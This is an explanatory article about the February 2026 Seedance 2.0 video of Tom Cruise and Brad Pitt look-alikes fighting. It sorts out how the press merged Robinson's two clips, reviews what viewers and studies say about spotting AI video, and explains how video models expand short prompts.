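# How Ruairi Robinson made the Seedance 2.0 clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt

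## What did Robinson post, and when?

In February 2026, the Irish film director Ruairi Robinson posted a 15-second video on X showing likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fistfight. Neither actor took part. Robinson made the video with Seedance 2.0, an AI video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and wrote in the caption that it came from a two-line prompt, or written instruction. Deseret News (2026) reported that within days the video had drawn millions of views and the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large American studios, had called on ByteDance to stop what the association described as copyright infringement.

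Robinson posted more than one such video, and press accounts often treat two of them as one. The first clip is the fight with the caption about a two-line prompt. In another, the two figures speak, and the caption reads "Jeffrey Epstein knew too much", a reference to the American financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. That caption doesn't mention a two-line prompt, so any account of how Robinson made the fight needs to distinguish the two clips.

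### The director and the generator

Robinson had worked with computer-made pictures long before the Seedance clip. The Times, in *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* (2026), described him as a 48-year-old science-fiction film-maker born in Dublin. The Quinzaine des cinéastes, the directors' programme that runs alongside the Cannes film festival, lists his main credits in a short biography. His first computer-animated short, *Fifty Percent Grey*, received an Oscar nomination in 2002. He moved into live action with *The Silent City*, about soldiers crossing a ruined landscape, and also made *Blinky™*, about a robot helper that turns murderous. His first feature was *The Last Days on Mars* (2013), a science-fiction horror film with Liev Schreiber. Two years later he directed a teaser for a proposed feature, *The Leviathan*, which spread widely online, as the Cruise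 and Pitt clip later did.

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in early February 2026, according to the model's technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). The model generates picture and sound together, in clips of 4 to 15 seconds. In text-to-video, the user supplies only a written prompt. In image-to-video, the user adds a still picture for the model to animate. In reference-to-video, the user adds images, video or audio to guide the faces, movement, camera work or sound; this is also called video-to-video when the guide is a video. ByteDance's platform accepted up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips at once, along with the prompt.

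Robinson posted the clip a day or two before 12 February, the date on ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, described Seedance 2.0 as a beta version available only through Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese site for making images and video. Robinson, who is based in Los Angeles, gave no indication in the caption of how he had got access. Seedance 2.5 has since replaced 2.0 as ByteDance's top model, and ByteDance presented it in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* as capable of 30-second stories.

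### The two posts

Kotaku (2026), a video-game news site, reproduced the full caption of the first clip, which begins "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2". Robinson added that if the people who keep saying "hollywood is cooked" were right, "maybe the hollywood is cooked guys are cooked too idk".

"Cooked" is internet slang for finished, and "idk" stands for "I don't know". The targets of the joke were familiar by then. In *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video’s next big hope*, an article for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) noted that generative AI enthusiasts are fond of declaring the traditional entertainment industry cooked. Robinson seems to have meant that the enthusiasts are no safer, because if two lines of text are enough to produce a film fight, skill at prompting is worth little too. Kotaku called the post a bold claim, which is a fair description of the opening sentence, though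 the rest is more noncommittal.

Sources disagree by a day about when Robinson posted the first clip. In *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted*, published by Entertainment Weekly on Friday 13 February, Stenzel (2026) wrote that Robinson had shared it on Tuesday, which was 10 February. IBTimes UK, in *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*, gave 11 February. Kotaku's article gives 10 February in its text, but the copy of the post embedded just below is dated 11 February.

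Time zones probably explain the difference. Midnight in Dublin and London is 4 p.m. in Los Angeles and 7 p.m. in New York. If Robinson posted between then and midnight American time, an American reporter would date the post 10 February, while an Irish or British reporter, or a website that uses universal time, would date it 11 February. None of the reports gives the hour, so this is an inference, but it would make both dates correct.

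The Epstein clip is also dated 11 February on the copy of the post that RTÉ (2026), Ireland's public broadcaster, embedded in an article later that month. The embedded copies show the day but not the time, so they do not establish which video came first. The order is based on Stenzel's description of the Epstein clip as a follow-up in a similar location, "this time with dialogue". It is consistent with a 12 February report by ARY News, *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026), that Robinson had gone on to share several variations of the scene with different dialogue, characters and camera angles. Variants with zombies and robots followed.

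Stenzel reported that by the evening of 13 February, the first clip had more than 1.4 million views and the Epstein clip had more than 3 million. IBTimes UK gave a figure of 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, which is close to Stenzel's count for the first clip. So in those first days, more people probably watched the Epstein clip than the first one, which Robinson had captioned as the product of a two-line prompt.

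Later totals are harder to use. On 16 February, Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) reported more than 5 million views for the fight but didn't identify the clip. Stenzel's two figures from three days earlier add up to about 4.4 million, so the later total could cover both posts. It could also cover the Epstein clip alone after a busy weekend, or include copies that other accounts uploaded.

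### How reports merged the clips

Some of the most detailed coverage confuses the two clips. The Times, which spoke to Robinson and published its article in March, described a single event in which he typed a two-line prompt and, minutes later, Seedance 2.0 returned a 15-second sequence of the two men arguing about Epstein's death. That account combines the claim about the two-line prompt, which was made about the first clip, with the pictures and dialogue of the Epstein clip. Trabucchi did the same in *The (fake) video that makes Hollywood tremble*, an article for the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. RTÉ embedded only the Epstein clip and presented it as the post that had started the dispute.

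The Times may be right, since Robinson may have told the newspaper that the Epstein clip also came from a two-line prompt. But its sentence about the prompt doesn't quote him, and the simpler explanation is that a reporter combined a well-known caption with a better-known video. Stenzel, writing in the same week as the posts, attached the caption to the fight without dialogue, not to the Epstein clip.

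Merging the two clips changes how much a two-line prompt is supposed to have produced. A prompt for a wordless fight has to name two men and an action, and perhaps a place. For the Epstein clip, either the prompt also included the dialogue, which would fill much of the two lines, or the model generated it without being given any. Readers who know only the merged version will credit Robinson with a claim he did not make in writing.

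Coverage also mixed up reactions to the two clips. Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, wrote "It's likely over for us" when he shared the first clip, according to Stenzel. The Times quoted Reese right after describing the Epstein clip, which made it seem that the dialogue was part of what alarmed him.

One outlet, No Film School, wrote in *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* that the clip came from a Chinese company and that Robinson then tweeted it. Taken literally, this would mean that Robinson shared the clip but did not make it. The site gave no source and may only have meant that a Chinese company owns the generator. Robinson's caption and his remark to The Times that he had made the Epstein video "as a dumb joke" are evidence against the literal reading.

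### What the caption claimed

Robinson's factual claim about the first clip was nine words long. It named the tool and gave the prompt's length as two lines. Several reports claimed more than this. Deseret News wrote that the tool had generated the scene "entirely on its own", and IBTimes UK wrote that two lines of text were all it took. The film site mxdwn changed the two lines to two sentences, but a line can hold half a sentence or several short ones, depending on the width of the text window.

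Robinson did not give the wording of his prompt, so it is unclear how much of the fight he asked for and how much the model supplied. The prompt may have named Cruise and Pitt or only described them, and it may or may not have mentioned camera angles, blows or the setting. Two lines would be short compared with the text-to-video prompt for a pair skating scene in ByteDance's launch post, which runs to well over a hundred words and describes the camera position, the skaters' mistake and recovery, and their costumes.

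Robinson also did not say whether he had uploaded anything. A short prompt is not evidence of text-to-video, because users also write prompts for the other methods, and those can be just as short. One of ByteDance's image-to-video examples consists of a picture and two sentences about a girl hanging up laundry. "This was a 2 line prompt" would be true even if Robinson had uploaded photographs or a video along with the two lines. It therefore doesn't rule out an allegation by the writer and software developer Aron Peterson that green-screen footage of stunt performers had guided the fight. Kotaku reported the allegation, as did The A.V. Club's *Hollywood uncooked as viral Cruise vs. Pitt video looks like another AI con-job*.

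The Decoder reported that ByteDance was blocking realistic human faces in uploaded material, and ByteDance wrote on 12 February that using a real person's portrait as a reference required identity verification or legal authorisation. If those rules worked as intended when Robinson made the clip, he could not simply have uploaded a photograph of Cruise. The rules are weaker evidence against his using reference pictures if he ran the model somewhere other than Jimeng, the site The Decoder was describing, or if the block worked poorly in its first days.

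It is also unknown how many attempts Robinson made. A user can run one prompt many times, get a different video each time and post only the best. In ByteDance's own evaluation, about 67 per cent of the model's text-to-video results scored 4 or higher for motion on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 51 per cent did so for following the prompt. Those rates were high compared with rival models in the same test, and a good result on the first attempt is quite believable. But a director would still discard many of the results, which may be why someone would run a prompt more than once.

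Robinson also didn't mention editing in the caption. Seedance 2.0 can generate up to 15 seconds of video at a time, and ByteDance advertises that its output can include several shots, so a single run could have produced the whole 15-second clip, including the cuts. Someone could also have assembled it from shorter pieces and trimmed or retouched them. Robinson had made effects films for two decades and would have known how to do this.

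## What do the clips show, and what is heard?

The first clip shows two men in black fighting in poor light on a damaged concrete structure above a city. No reviewer reports that either man speaks. In the Epstein clip, the two men also argue, and the ending is different. Most published descriptions are only a sentence or two long, and several details come from a single writer.

### The fight in the first clip

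The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) placed the fight on "a crumbling rooftop at twilight". The article was probably describing the first clip, since it mentioned a two-sentence prompt and no dialogue, but it did not quote Robinson's caption. No Film School called the setting desolate and concrete and noted that both men wore all black.

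The men start at opposite ends of a balcony, according to mxdwn (2026), which embedded the first clip. In *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt*, an article for the film site KinoCheck, Corbelle Fraga wrote that they face each other, run at each other and start throwing punches. An opening like this lets the audience see both figures at full length and tell them apart before the action gets close and fast.

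Less is on record about the fight itself. Corbelle Fraga described a fierce exchange between evenly matched opponents, and mxdwn mentioned fists and ducking, but neither gave the order of the blows. Barmack (2026), in *When Pitt Fought Cruise*, an article for the Hollywood newsletter The Ankler, described a short sequence in which Pitt steps forward with a tightened jaw, Cruise stands tensed across from him, the camera arcs, a punch lands and a counterattack follows. Barmack did not say which of the two clips this was.

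According to mxdwn, Cruise finishes the fight with a roundhouse kick. Corbelle Fraga mentioned no kick, only that the fight stops abruptly after 15 seconds. Both would be right if the footage ends on the kick or just after it.

### Rooftop, bridge or void

The New York Times, No Film School and Tilly (2026), in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*, place the fight on a rooftop. The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood’s Worst Nightmare* calls the rooftop "metropolitan", and Davies, in the Los Angeles Times story *Viral AI video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise shakes Hollywood*, puts the men "atop a building".

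Other writers described the setting as a bridge. Corbelle Fraga called it battered, Tangermann's *New AI Video Generator Is So Impressive That It’s Scaring Hollywood* called it partially broken, and TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026) described the ruins of a city bridge. Stenzel wrote of a Los Angeles overpass, without explaining how the city could be recognised. Two outlets barely described the setting. TVBEurope's *AI-created clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise goes viral, draws criticism* mentioned only a "gloomy backdrop", and The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over"* described the men sparring in a "gray void".

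Some of this could come from reporters confusing the two clips, but not all of it. Stenzel, mxdwn, Corbelle Fraga and The A.V. Club were almost certainly watching the same 15 seconds, because each tied their description to the post about a two-line prompt. Between them, they described an overpass, a balcony, a bridge and a void.

The descriptions most likely differ because the picture contains very little to identify the place. They have in common a raised, grey, broken surface and dim light, which would suit a roof or a bridge equally well. A feature film would normally show where the scene is happening with an establishing shot, a wide view of the location. If the first clip has one, it did not make the location clear to these writers.

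A vague setting also makes the scene easier to fake. No Film School described "a pretty boring roof of a nondescript city" and suspected that the illusion would fail with recognisable landmarks and more natural costumes. That guess is reasonable, because viewers who know a building can notice when a window is in the wrong place.

### Camera, cuts and punches

No Film School noted several camera angles in the first clip. A film crew gets these by running several cameras at once or by repeating the action for one camera in different positions, and an editor then joins the shots. Cutting between shots helps make a missed punch look real. The audience sees a fist start forward in one shot and a head snap back in the next, and assumes the punch landed. Camera position can also hide a miss within one shot. If the camera looks over the victim's shoulder, the fist can pass well clear of the face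 without the gap showing.

The performers have to help create the illusion. *Inside the Gen V Fight Sequence Films*, the production company MCH's account of a shoot for Amazon's Prime Video, describes how the stunt coordinator John Koyama trained pairs of participants in timing, reactions and simple tricks for making a fight convincing. He also worked with the camera team on the angles. The crew used five cameras to give the editors plenty of choice.

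Generated figures can't be hurt, so their punches don't have to miss and there is no miss to hide. But viewers have learned from films what a screen fight looks like, and they expect quick cuts and heads snapping back. How these cuts affect viewers is a separate question from how Seedance 2.0 produces them.

A director can also film a fight with hardly any cuts. The American Society of Cinematographers published an account of one such scene, in which the camera operator Andre Perron used a Steadicam, a stabilising rig worn on the body. Perron began with the rig resting on a box to keep the picture still. When the two fighting men flew into a study, he lifted it and followed them in, then back through the living room and kitchen to a stairwell, in the same move. In a take like that, every blow has to look right from wherever the camera is.

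Short shots suit AI video particularly well because each one leaves less time for anything to go wrong. Pulliam-Moore described their use in *Jia Zhangke's Dance*, a short film that the Chinese director made with Seedance 2.0. Its very short shots are edited to seem like parts of longer takes. People in the background sometimes disappear and reappear, and objects moving in the foreground help to hide the mistakes. Reviewers of Robinson's first clip mentioned only the two fighters, so it probably had no crowd in which such mistakes could appear.

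The camera also seems to move a good deal. The New York Times described sweeping camera angles, and No Film School called the movement kinetic. In a sweeping shot, the camera travels past or around the actors, and the background shifts behind them. This is harder to fake than a still view because the fighters and the concrete have to keep their shapes as the angle changes. Aron Peterson also saw the small, irregular shake of a handheld camera in the fight and, Kotaku reported, took it as a sign that the clip was built on real footage.

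Faces and clothes also have to match from one shot to the next. Trabucchi wrote that the shape of a face or the lighting often drifted between shots in earlier video models, and that Seedance 2.0 was steadier. Croma's *Is Hollywood cooked?* (2026), a post on an Indian electronics retailer's blog, found that characters in the Seedance clips then circulating kept their faces and clothing across cuts. Neither source examined Robinson's fight shot by shot. The black outfits would have helped, since plain dark clothing has no pattern or lettering that could change.

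ByteDance listed unstable detail and difficulty keeping several subjects consistent among Seedance 2.0's remaining limitations, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A fight between two famous men tests that consistency. To the clip's credit, even its harsher reviewers did not complain of a face changing halfway through.

### The Epstein clip

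The Epstein clip looks much like the first one. RTÉ described choreographed fighting and sweeping camera movements on top of a high-rise building. nss magazine's *We thought it was a movie but it's Seedance 2.0* (2026) described a rooftop fight with a sunset and spoken lines, but it merged the two clips, so the sunset may come from either.

The Pitt figure shouts, "You killed Jeffrey Epstein, you animal," and adds that Epstein "was a good man". The Cruise figure answers that Epstein "knew too much about our Russia operations" and had to die, "and now you die too". The Times reported that the Cruise figure then forces the Pitt figure to the ground. No published description gives their opening positions or says whether they run at each other.

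The lines are fictional and neither actor spoke them, so they are not evidence of anything about Epstein's death or either man. Robinson called the video a dumb joke, and the dialogue does sound like a thriller parody, with a villain who explains the motive during a fight.

Robinson appears to have generated the second clip separately rather than adding voices to the first. If mxdwn and The Times described the clips correctly, one fight ends with a kick and the other with a man forced down. Stenzel's phrase "a similar location" also suggests a separate scene.

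### What is heard

The soundtrack of a film fight normally has several layers. Sound editors add the smack of each blow afterwards, because a real punch makes a dull noise and a staged one may make none. Background noise, such as wind or traffic, makes the place seem real and keeps the sound continuous across cuts. The other layers are voices and music, which sets the mood.

The New York Times gave the best description of the first clip's sound, mentioning "crisp sound effects and haunting music". It did not say what the effects were, though they presumably included the blows. TechRadar listed the audio, location, set design and choreography among the parts of the video that people would usually create. No reviewer quoted any speech from the clip, and Stenzel mentioned dialogue only in the follow-up.

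RTÉ reported that the Epstein clip has atmospheric music as well as dialogue. Stenzel found Pitt's voice strikingly similar to the real actor's and Cruise's similarly realistic, while nss magazine considered the voices indistinguishable from the originals. Deccan Herald's *ByteDance Seedance 2.0*, which embedded a copy from another X account, said the lip movements matched the words perfectly. These are journalists' opinions, based on a few shouted sentences, and none reported comparing the voices with recordings.

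It is harder to tell which clip has background noise, because Trabucchi mentioned it in an account that merged the two. The Epstein clip very likely has impact sounds, since it shows a fight, but they are also poorly documented because descriptions of the clip focus on what the men say. It is unclear from the reviews whether Robinson kept the music that the model produced or added some afterwards.

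### Polish and faults

The look of the fight impressed most reviewers. Kotaku doubted Robinson's account but wrote that the fight appeared well choreographed, competently shot and appropriately lit. IBTimes UK praised the choreography and lighting and thought the facial expressions held up on a second viewing. Barmack also admired the faces, including the asymmetrical way Pitt's jaw tightens. Reese told The New York Times that the video had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine, and wrote on X that he was blown away "because it is so professional".

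Simu Liu, who starred as a martial artist in Marvel's *Shang-Chi*, laughed at the fight in a post that Tilly quoted. He called it "absolutely dogsh*t" and said anyone who had ever watched a martial arts film would know that. He did not list the mistakes, but he has performed screen fights for a living, so his opinion of the moves deserves more weight than that of a reporter who found them slick.

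No Film School thought the lighting and fluid movement were startlingly close to an expensive studio film, but complained that there were too many edits and that the fighting looked more like television than cinema because no professional seemed to have choreographed it. The men appeared to be pulling their punches, which the site found funny when no real people were involved. Peterson noticed the same thing, along with reactions to punches that had clearly missed. Redmond (2026), in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, quoted him treating this as evidence that stunt performers had been filmed.

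No Film School also mentioned "some uncanny valley stuff", without saying where. The uncanny valley is the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human.

Reviewers who admired the clip wrote mostly about light, faces and camera movement, and often mentioned the choreography only in passing, whereas Liu was judging the martial arts. The fairest description of the scene is probably that it is beautifully lit but badly fought, like plenty of real action films.

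The A.V. Club objected to the idea as much as the execution. It compared the clip to a fight directed by the Wachowskis, who made *The Matrix*, with new faces added, and found the variants with zombies and robots equally uninspired. Heather Anne Campbell, a writer and executive producer on the animated series *Rick and Morty*, told The New York Times that she had not yet seen anything good from Seedance, though she was referring to the clips filling her social media accounts, not this fight in particular. No Film School's last complaint was about length. The site was not very worried by a fifteen-second clip and wanted to see a story hold together for at least five minutes.

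## Did viewers take it for real film footage?

Press coverage of Robinson's clips doesn't appear to name anyone who believed that Cruise and Pitt had really filmed the fight, although several headlines imply that many people did. Reporters documented two other reactions much better. Some people knew the video was AI-generated but thought it was impossible to distinguish from film, and some thought it looked good enough for a cinema. Coverage often describes these reactions by saying that the clip fooled people, but viewers can admire an AI video without believing it's real. They can also be fooled on a phone by a video that would look poor on a cinema screen.

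### Evidence of mistaken belief

The strongest claim that the video fooled viewers is in the headline of Trabucchi's article, which includes the words "he fooled us all" in an AI-translated English version. But Trabucchi called the video "blatantly fake" in the article and quoted the caption in which Robinson named Seedance 2. IBTimes UK wrote that the fight was convincing enough to "fool half the internet" but gave no example of anyone it had fooled. ARY News, in *Brad Pitt vs Tom Cruise goes viral and Hollywood is terrified* (2026), wrote only that it "could fool anyone scrolling through social feeds", and embedded Robinson's original caption.

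Other outlets presented the use of AI as a surprise. Inside Edition described an all-out brawl, then added, "Turns out, it was all AI-generated." Protothema's *Artificial Intelligence and how far it can go* (2026) assured readers that the fight was not a trailer for an upcoming film. NE Herald, in *Seedance 2.0 just made Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight* (2026), wrote that the "revelation" of AI had amazed viewers, but quoted none of them. These reports don't establish that viewers were fooled, since reporters like to stage a reveal and can do so whether or not anyone was confused, though some viewers may well have expected a film.

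Anyone who read Robinson's caption on the first clip knew that it was AI. More viewers may have mistaken the Epstein clip for real film footage, because its caption mentions neither AI nor Seedance and it probably had the larger audience in the first days. RTÉ referred to "a simple disclaimer" that AI had made the footage, but the caption of the post it embedded contains no disclaimer. The writer may have been thinking of the caption on the first clip. But to take the Epstein clip for real, anyone who heard the dialogue would have had to believe that two of the world's biggest stars had made a film about murdering Jeffrey Epstein, and many would have suspected a joke.

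The copies that news outlets embedded from other accounts still came with a mention of AI, even if they lacked Robinson's own words. IBTimes UK used one posted on 11 February by an account called FearBuck, which described it as AI-generated. Calfkicker (2026), a martial arts site, used another from the same day, whose poster credited Seedance 2.0. Neither outlet made clear which of Robinson's clips the copy contained. Deccan Herald wrote that only the watermark on its copy of the Epstein clip showed that the video was AI-generated, but the text of that post also described someone testing ByteDance's new model. Copies without any label may have circulated in private messages or on other platforms, where reporters were less likely to see them.

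The public reactions suggest that most viewers knew the clip was AI-generated. The Free Press Journal's *Brad Pitt & Tom Cruise AI Fight Video Goes Viral* reports that X users who saw the Epstein clip expressed shock at how realistic the AI visuals looked, and that many replied that Hollywood was cooked. That reply makes sense only if they knew that no studio had made the video. The closest thing to an account from a deceived viewer is a remark that IBTimes UK attributed to an unnamed X user: "If I can't trust Brad Pitt throwing a punch, I can't trust anything." The clip had evidently shaken this person, but they didn't claim to have believed it was real.

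Two public registers of AI incidents offer little evidence about whether viewers thought the footage was real. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1377* (2026) lists "epistemic integrity", roughly the public's ability to know what is true, among the things the video allegedly harmed, but it describes no case of deception. The database's automatic classifier filed the incident under the devaluation of human effort, although misinformation was an available category. The OECD's *Hollywood Outrage Over AI-Generated Video Using Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt's Likenesses* (2026) concerns copyright, consent and labour rights. That entry is also a poor guide to what viewers believed because it is partly AI-generated and at one point calls the generator "Synthesia 2.0".

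There is only a little anecdotal evidence that viewers mistook the clips for real film footage. The clips drew millions of views, so some people very likely did take one for a real film, if only for a few seconds, but nobody has counted them. The sceptics who thought the clips were altered footage of stunt performers are a separate group, because they didn't believe that Cruise or Pitt had taken part.

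### Why a misreading would be easy

A widescreen video on a phone held upright is about seven centimetres wide. When both fighters are in view at full length, each face is a few millimetres high, too small to show strange skin or a badly formed ear. No Film School dismissed the first clip as "nothing more than a reel" to scroll past on the toilet, and many people must have watched it while scrolling on their phones.

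The clip lasts fifteen seconds, which gives viewers little time to doubt it. They need the first few seconds to work out who is fighting, and the quick cuts end each shot before they can inspect it. People scrolling through a feed have little reason to replay the video unless something already looks wrong.

Viewers may also miss signs of AI because they are looking at another part of the picture. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching five-second videos, half of them real and half made with Google's Veo 3.1. The participants first described what happened in 20 videos, then judged whether another 20 were real or AI-generated. In one generated video, a burning stick pops a balloon while, elsewhere in the picture, one stick on a rotating device turns into two. People who only had to describe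 the video looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking for AI paid more attention to the device.

Punches and famous faces would probably hold viewers' attention in the same way, so a lump of concrete could change shape behind the fighters without many of them noticing. This is an extrapolation, because Shi and colleagues used scenes without human faces and chose the balloon video as an illustration.

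The two faces also help, because people can recognise Cruise or Pitt from a hairline or a jaw, even in a poor picture, and may then stop looking closely. A new film with both men would have been surprising but believable. They starred together in *Interview with the Vampire*, and Stenzel's article included a photograph of them at the London premiere of *F1*.

Finally, viewers don't expect a film fight to look like a real one. They are used to gloomy colours, music and men who keep fighting after blows that would put them in hospital. They also know that studios use digital effects, so they can mistake a waxy face or a weightless fall for ordinary effects work. A viewer could therefore have noticed that something was artificial and still believed that Cruise and Pitt had been filmed.

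### Could viewers have told without a label?

A film critic at The Daily Beast called the fight "virtually indistinguishable from reality". Mattmann, an AI specialist, judged the clip "extraordinarily difficult to distinguish from authentic film production" in *Dr. Chris Mattmann Joins Sky News Australia to Discuss Hyper-Realistic AI Video*. Their expertise gives both opinions some weight, but both already knew that the video was AI-generated, and people who know the answer are poor judges of whether they would have guessed it.

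Controlled studies avoid this problem by showing people a mix of real and generated videos without labels. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each participant watched 18 silent videos of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes, nine of them real and nine generated by OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 per cent of the videos correctly, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did almost equally well on real and generated videos.

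Xue and colleagues also asked participants how well they expected to do. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59 per cent right but got 45 per cent, which is worse than chance. On average, participants ranked themselves almost 13 percentile points too high. This is a reason to be wary of anyone who says they would have spotted Robinson's clip at once.

A smaller experiment is more relevant because it included film scenes. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half real and half AI-generated, and asked them to judge which kind each was. None of the participants had worked professionally in AI, computer graphics or video production. They judged 60 per cent of the clips correctly, but recognised only 43 per cent of the text-to-video clips as AI-generated. For text-to-video clips in the style of film and media, the figure was 55 per cent.

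That last figure is uncertain because Sarfraz and colleagues used only two text-to-video clips for each theme, so one unusually good or bad clip could have changed the result a lot. They also made each type of AI video with a different model. Participants recognised 79 per cent of the image-to-video clips, but that may have been because the model was weaker, not because the clips started from a picture.

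Videos of people are no easier to judge. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested an estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities, on silent five-second clips of one person speaking. The students correctly identified 76 per cent of the real clips and 52.6 per cent of those from recent generators. They caught about 77 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 47 per cent of those from Veo 3.1. One open-source model animated a still from a real video, and the students called its clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, so they could not tell the two apart.

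In these three studies, people who saw no label mistook text-to-video clips, or AI clips in general, for real ones roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the time. A short fight from a strong model could plausibly have fooled as many viewers if Robinson had posted it without naming the tool. But none of the studies tested Seedance 2.0 or a fight between film stars, and Shykula and colleagues' results varied enough between models that it is risky to apply one generator's figure to another.

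Participants knew they had to look for AI, which would have made them more alert than someone scrolling through X. But they didn't have a caption, replies or news stories to help them, all of which Robinson's audience had. Social media apps often play videos silently until the user taps on them, so the lack of sound matters less than it might seem. Someone who scrolled past the Epstein clip without sound would have missed its strangest feature, the dialogue.

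The 62.5 per cent from *Sure Enough to Share?* does not show that more than a third of Robinson's viewers were mistaken. To test this directly, researchers could mix the first clip, without its caption, with little-known fights from real films and show them to people who had never heard of the clip. It might now be hard to find enough such people.

### Good enough for a cinema?

Rhett Reese, the *Deadpool* screenwriter, has not said that the clip fooled him. He shared the first clip, which Robinson had labelled as AI, and his alarm was about what would come next. In a follow-up post on 11 February, which appears in The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning* (2026), Reese predicted that one person at a computer would soon make a film "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". He added that the film would be bad if the person had no talent and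 tremendous if the person had Christopher Nolan's. IBTimes UK paraphrased this prediction about future films as a comment on the quality of the 15-second clip.

The next day, Reese wrote that he was "terrified", that people he loved were facing the loss of their careers, and that he hadn't meant to sound "cavalier or flippant". According to Stenzel, he added that anyone who considered the fight "unimpressive slop" had nothing to worry about, but that he himself was "shook". He told The New York Times that he could see the technology "costing jobs all over the place" and that an AI screenplay would be cheaper than one of his. His argument depends on AI video being cheap and improving quickly, not on this clip being fit for a cinema.

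Many people thought Reese had overreacted. Redmond reported that X users "widely roasted" him, joking that of course the man who writes *Deadpool* would feel threatened by 15 seconds of punching. They had a point, because a fight depends less on writing than most parts of a film.

RTÉ's article went further than Reese on the quality of the footage. Its writer said that if the scene had played among the trailers at a cinema, "you may have been forgiven for thinking it was legitimate". This was a personal opinion about an imagined screening of the Epstein clip. The New Daily (2026) similarly wrote that the fight could have come from a big-budget action film. Both comparisons set a fairly low standard. Trailers consist of short, exciting fragments, and audiences don't expect them to make much sense. However, a cinema screen would make faults easier to see than a phone does.

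No Film School criticised the choreography and editing, and those complaints would apply on any screen. It put the clip at about 90 per cent of the required quality, but argued that the last 10 per cent is the hard part and expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The percentages are figurative, and video models have improved since February, but a clip can still impress people on X without being good enough for them to buy a ticket to see it.

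Heather Anne Campbell, a *Rick and Morty* writer, told The New York Times that the Seedance clips she had seen were "all just garbage" and that services like Seedance were at best "averaging machines", which blend what already exists. She argued that the greatest art was never made quickly or impersonally. In a Bluesky post quoted by IBTimes UK, she wrote that people with unlimited creative power were mostly producing fan fiction, "almost like the original ideas are the hardest part".

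The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* presented Campbell as not sharing Reese's worry, and she did say she wasn't yet afraid for her job. But she was judging the clips as art, while he was thinking about what studios would pay for. Both could be right, since studios have made money from films with no original ideas.

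## How can a short prompt produce a whole fight scene?

A two-line prompt can produce a whole fight because the video model fills in the details the user leaves out, which make up most of what appears on screen. ByteDance trained its video models on a very large collection of captioned footage, and they fill the gaps with what usually appears in similar footage. A separate language model probably also expands the prompt before the video model generates the clip.

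ByteDance has published much more about how well Seedance 2.0 performs than about how it works. Its technical paper, *Seedance 2.0*, consists mainly of test results, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. ByteDance described two earlier models more fully in *Seedance 1.0* (2025) and *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). It presents Seedance 2.0 as a continuation of them, so those papers are the best guide to its basic workings, though some details have probably changed.

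Suppose a user writes a prompt that names two film stars and describes them fighting on a ruined rooftop.

### Expanding the prompt

Video models learn from clips paired with written captions. The captions for Seedance 1.0 were long and detailed, covering actions, camera movements, people's appearance, the setting and the visual style. A dozen-word prompt about a rooftop fight has far less detail, and a model usually performs worse on prompts unlike the captions it was trained on.

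According to *Seedance 1.0*, ByteDance used a language model to rewrite each prompt as a detailed caption before passing it to the video model. Its engineers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from Alibaba, on user prompts matched with full captions. The rewrites sometimes departed from what the user had asked for, so the engineers trained the language model again on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites.

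For the rooftop fight, the rewritten caption might begin with two men in dark clothes at opposite ends of a cracked concrete roof at dusk. It might then describe them running at each other while the camera circles, followed by a right hook, a dodge and a kick. This caption is also invented, but it shows how much detail could be added to a short prompt without more work from the user.

Other developers use the same technique. *Wan* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's family of video models, describes instructing a language model to add details to a prompt without changing its original meaning. The instructions in *RAPO++* (2025), a research method for improving prompts, suggest adding camera language, light and atmosphere, and tell the language model to "conceive some additional actions", which for a fight could mean extra blows.

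The prompt-rewriting system in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) first expands the prompt into a short description of the action. It leaves out textures, exact colours and precise camera settings because language models tend to get them wrong. A second step turns the description into a structured caption with times for each action. The system also adds the clip's intended length to the prompt so that the last action doesn't fall after the end.

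ByteDance has not confirmed that Seedance 2.0 rewrites prompts, but it probably does, since the first Seedance model depended on that step. EvoLink, which resells access to the model, writes in its *Seedance 2.0 Complete Parameter Guide* that text-to-video can also use web search to enhance a prompt, though that feature may not have existed in February.

### Turning noise into video

The video model can't work with words directly. In Seedance 1.0, a separate language model turned the caption into tokens, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text and their meaning in context. For example, "fight" gets different numbers beside "rooftop" than beside "parliament".

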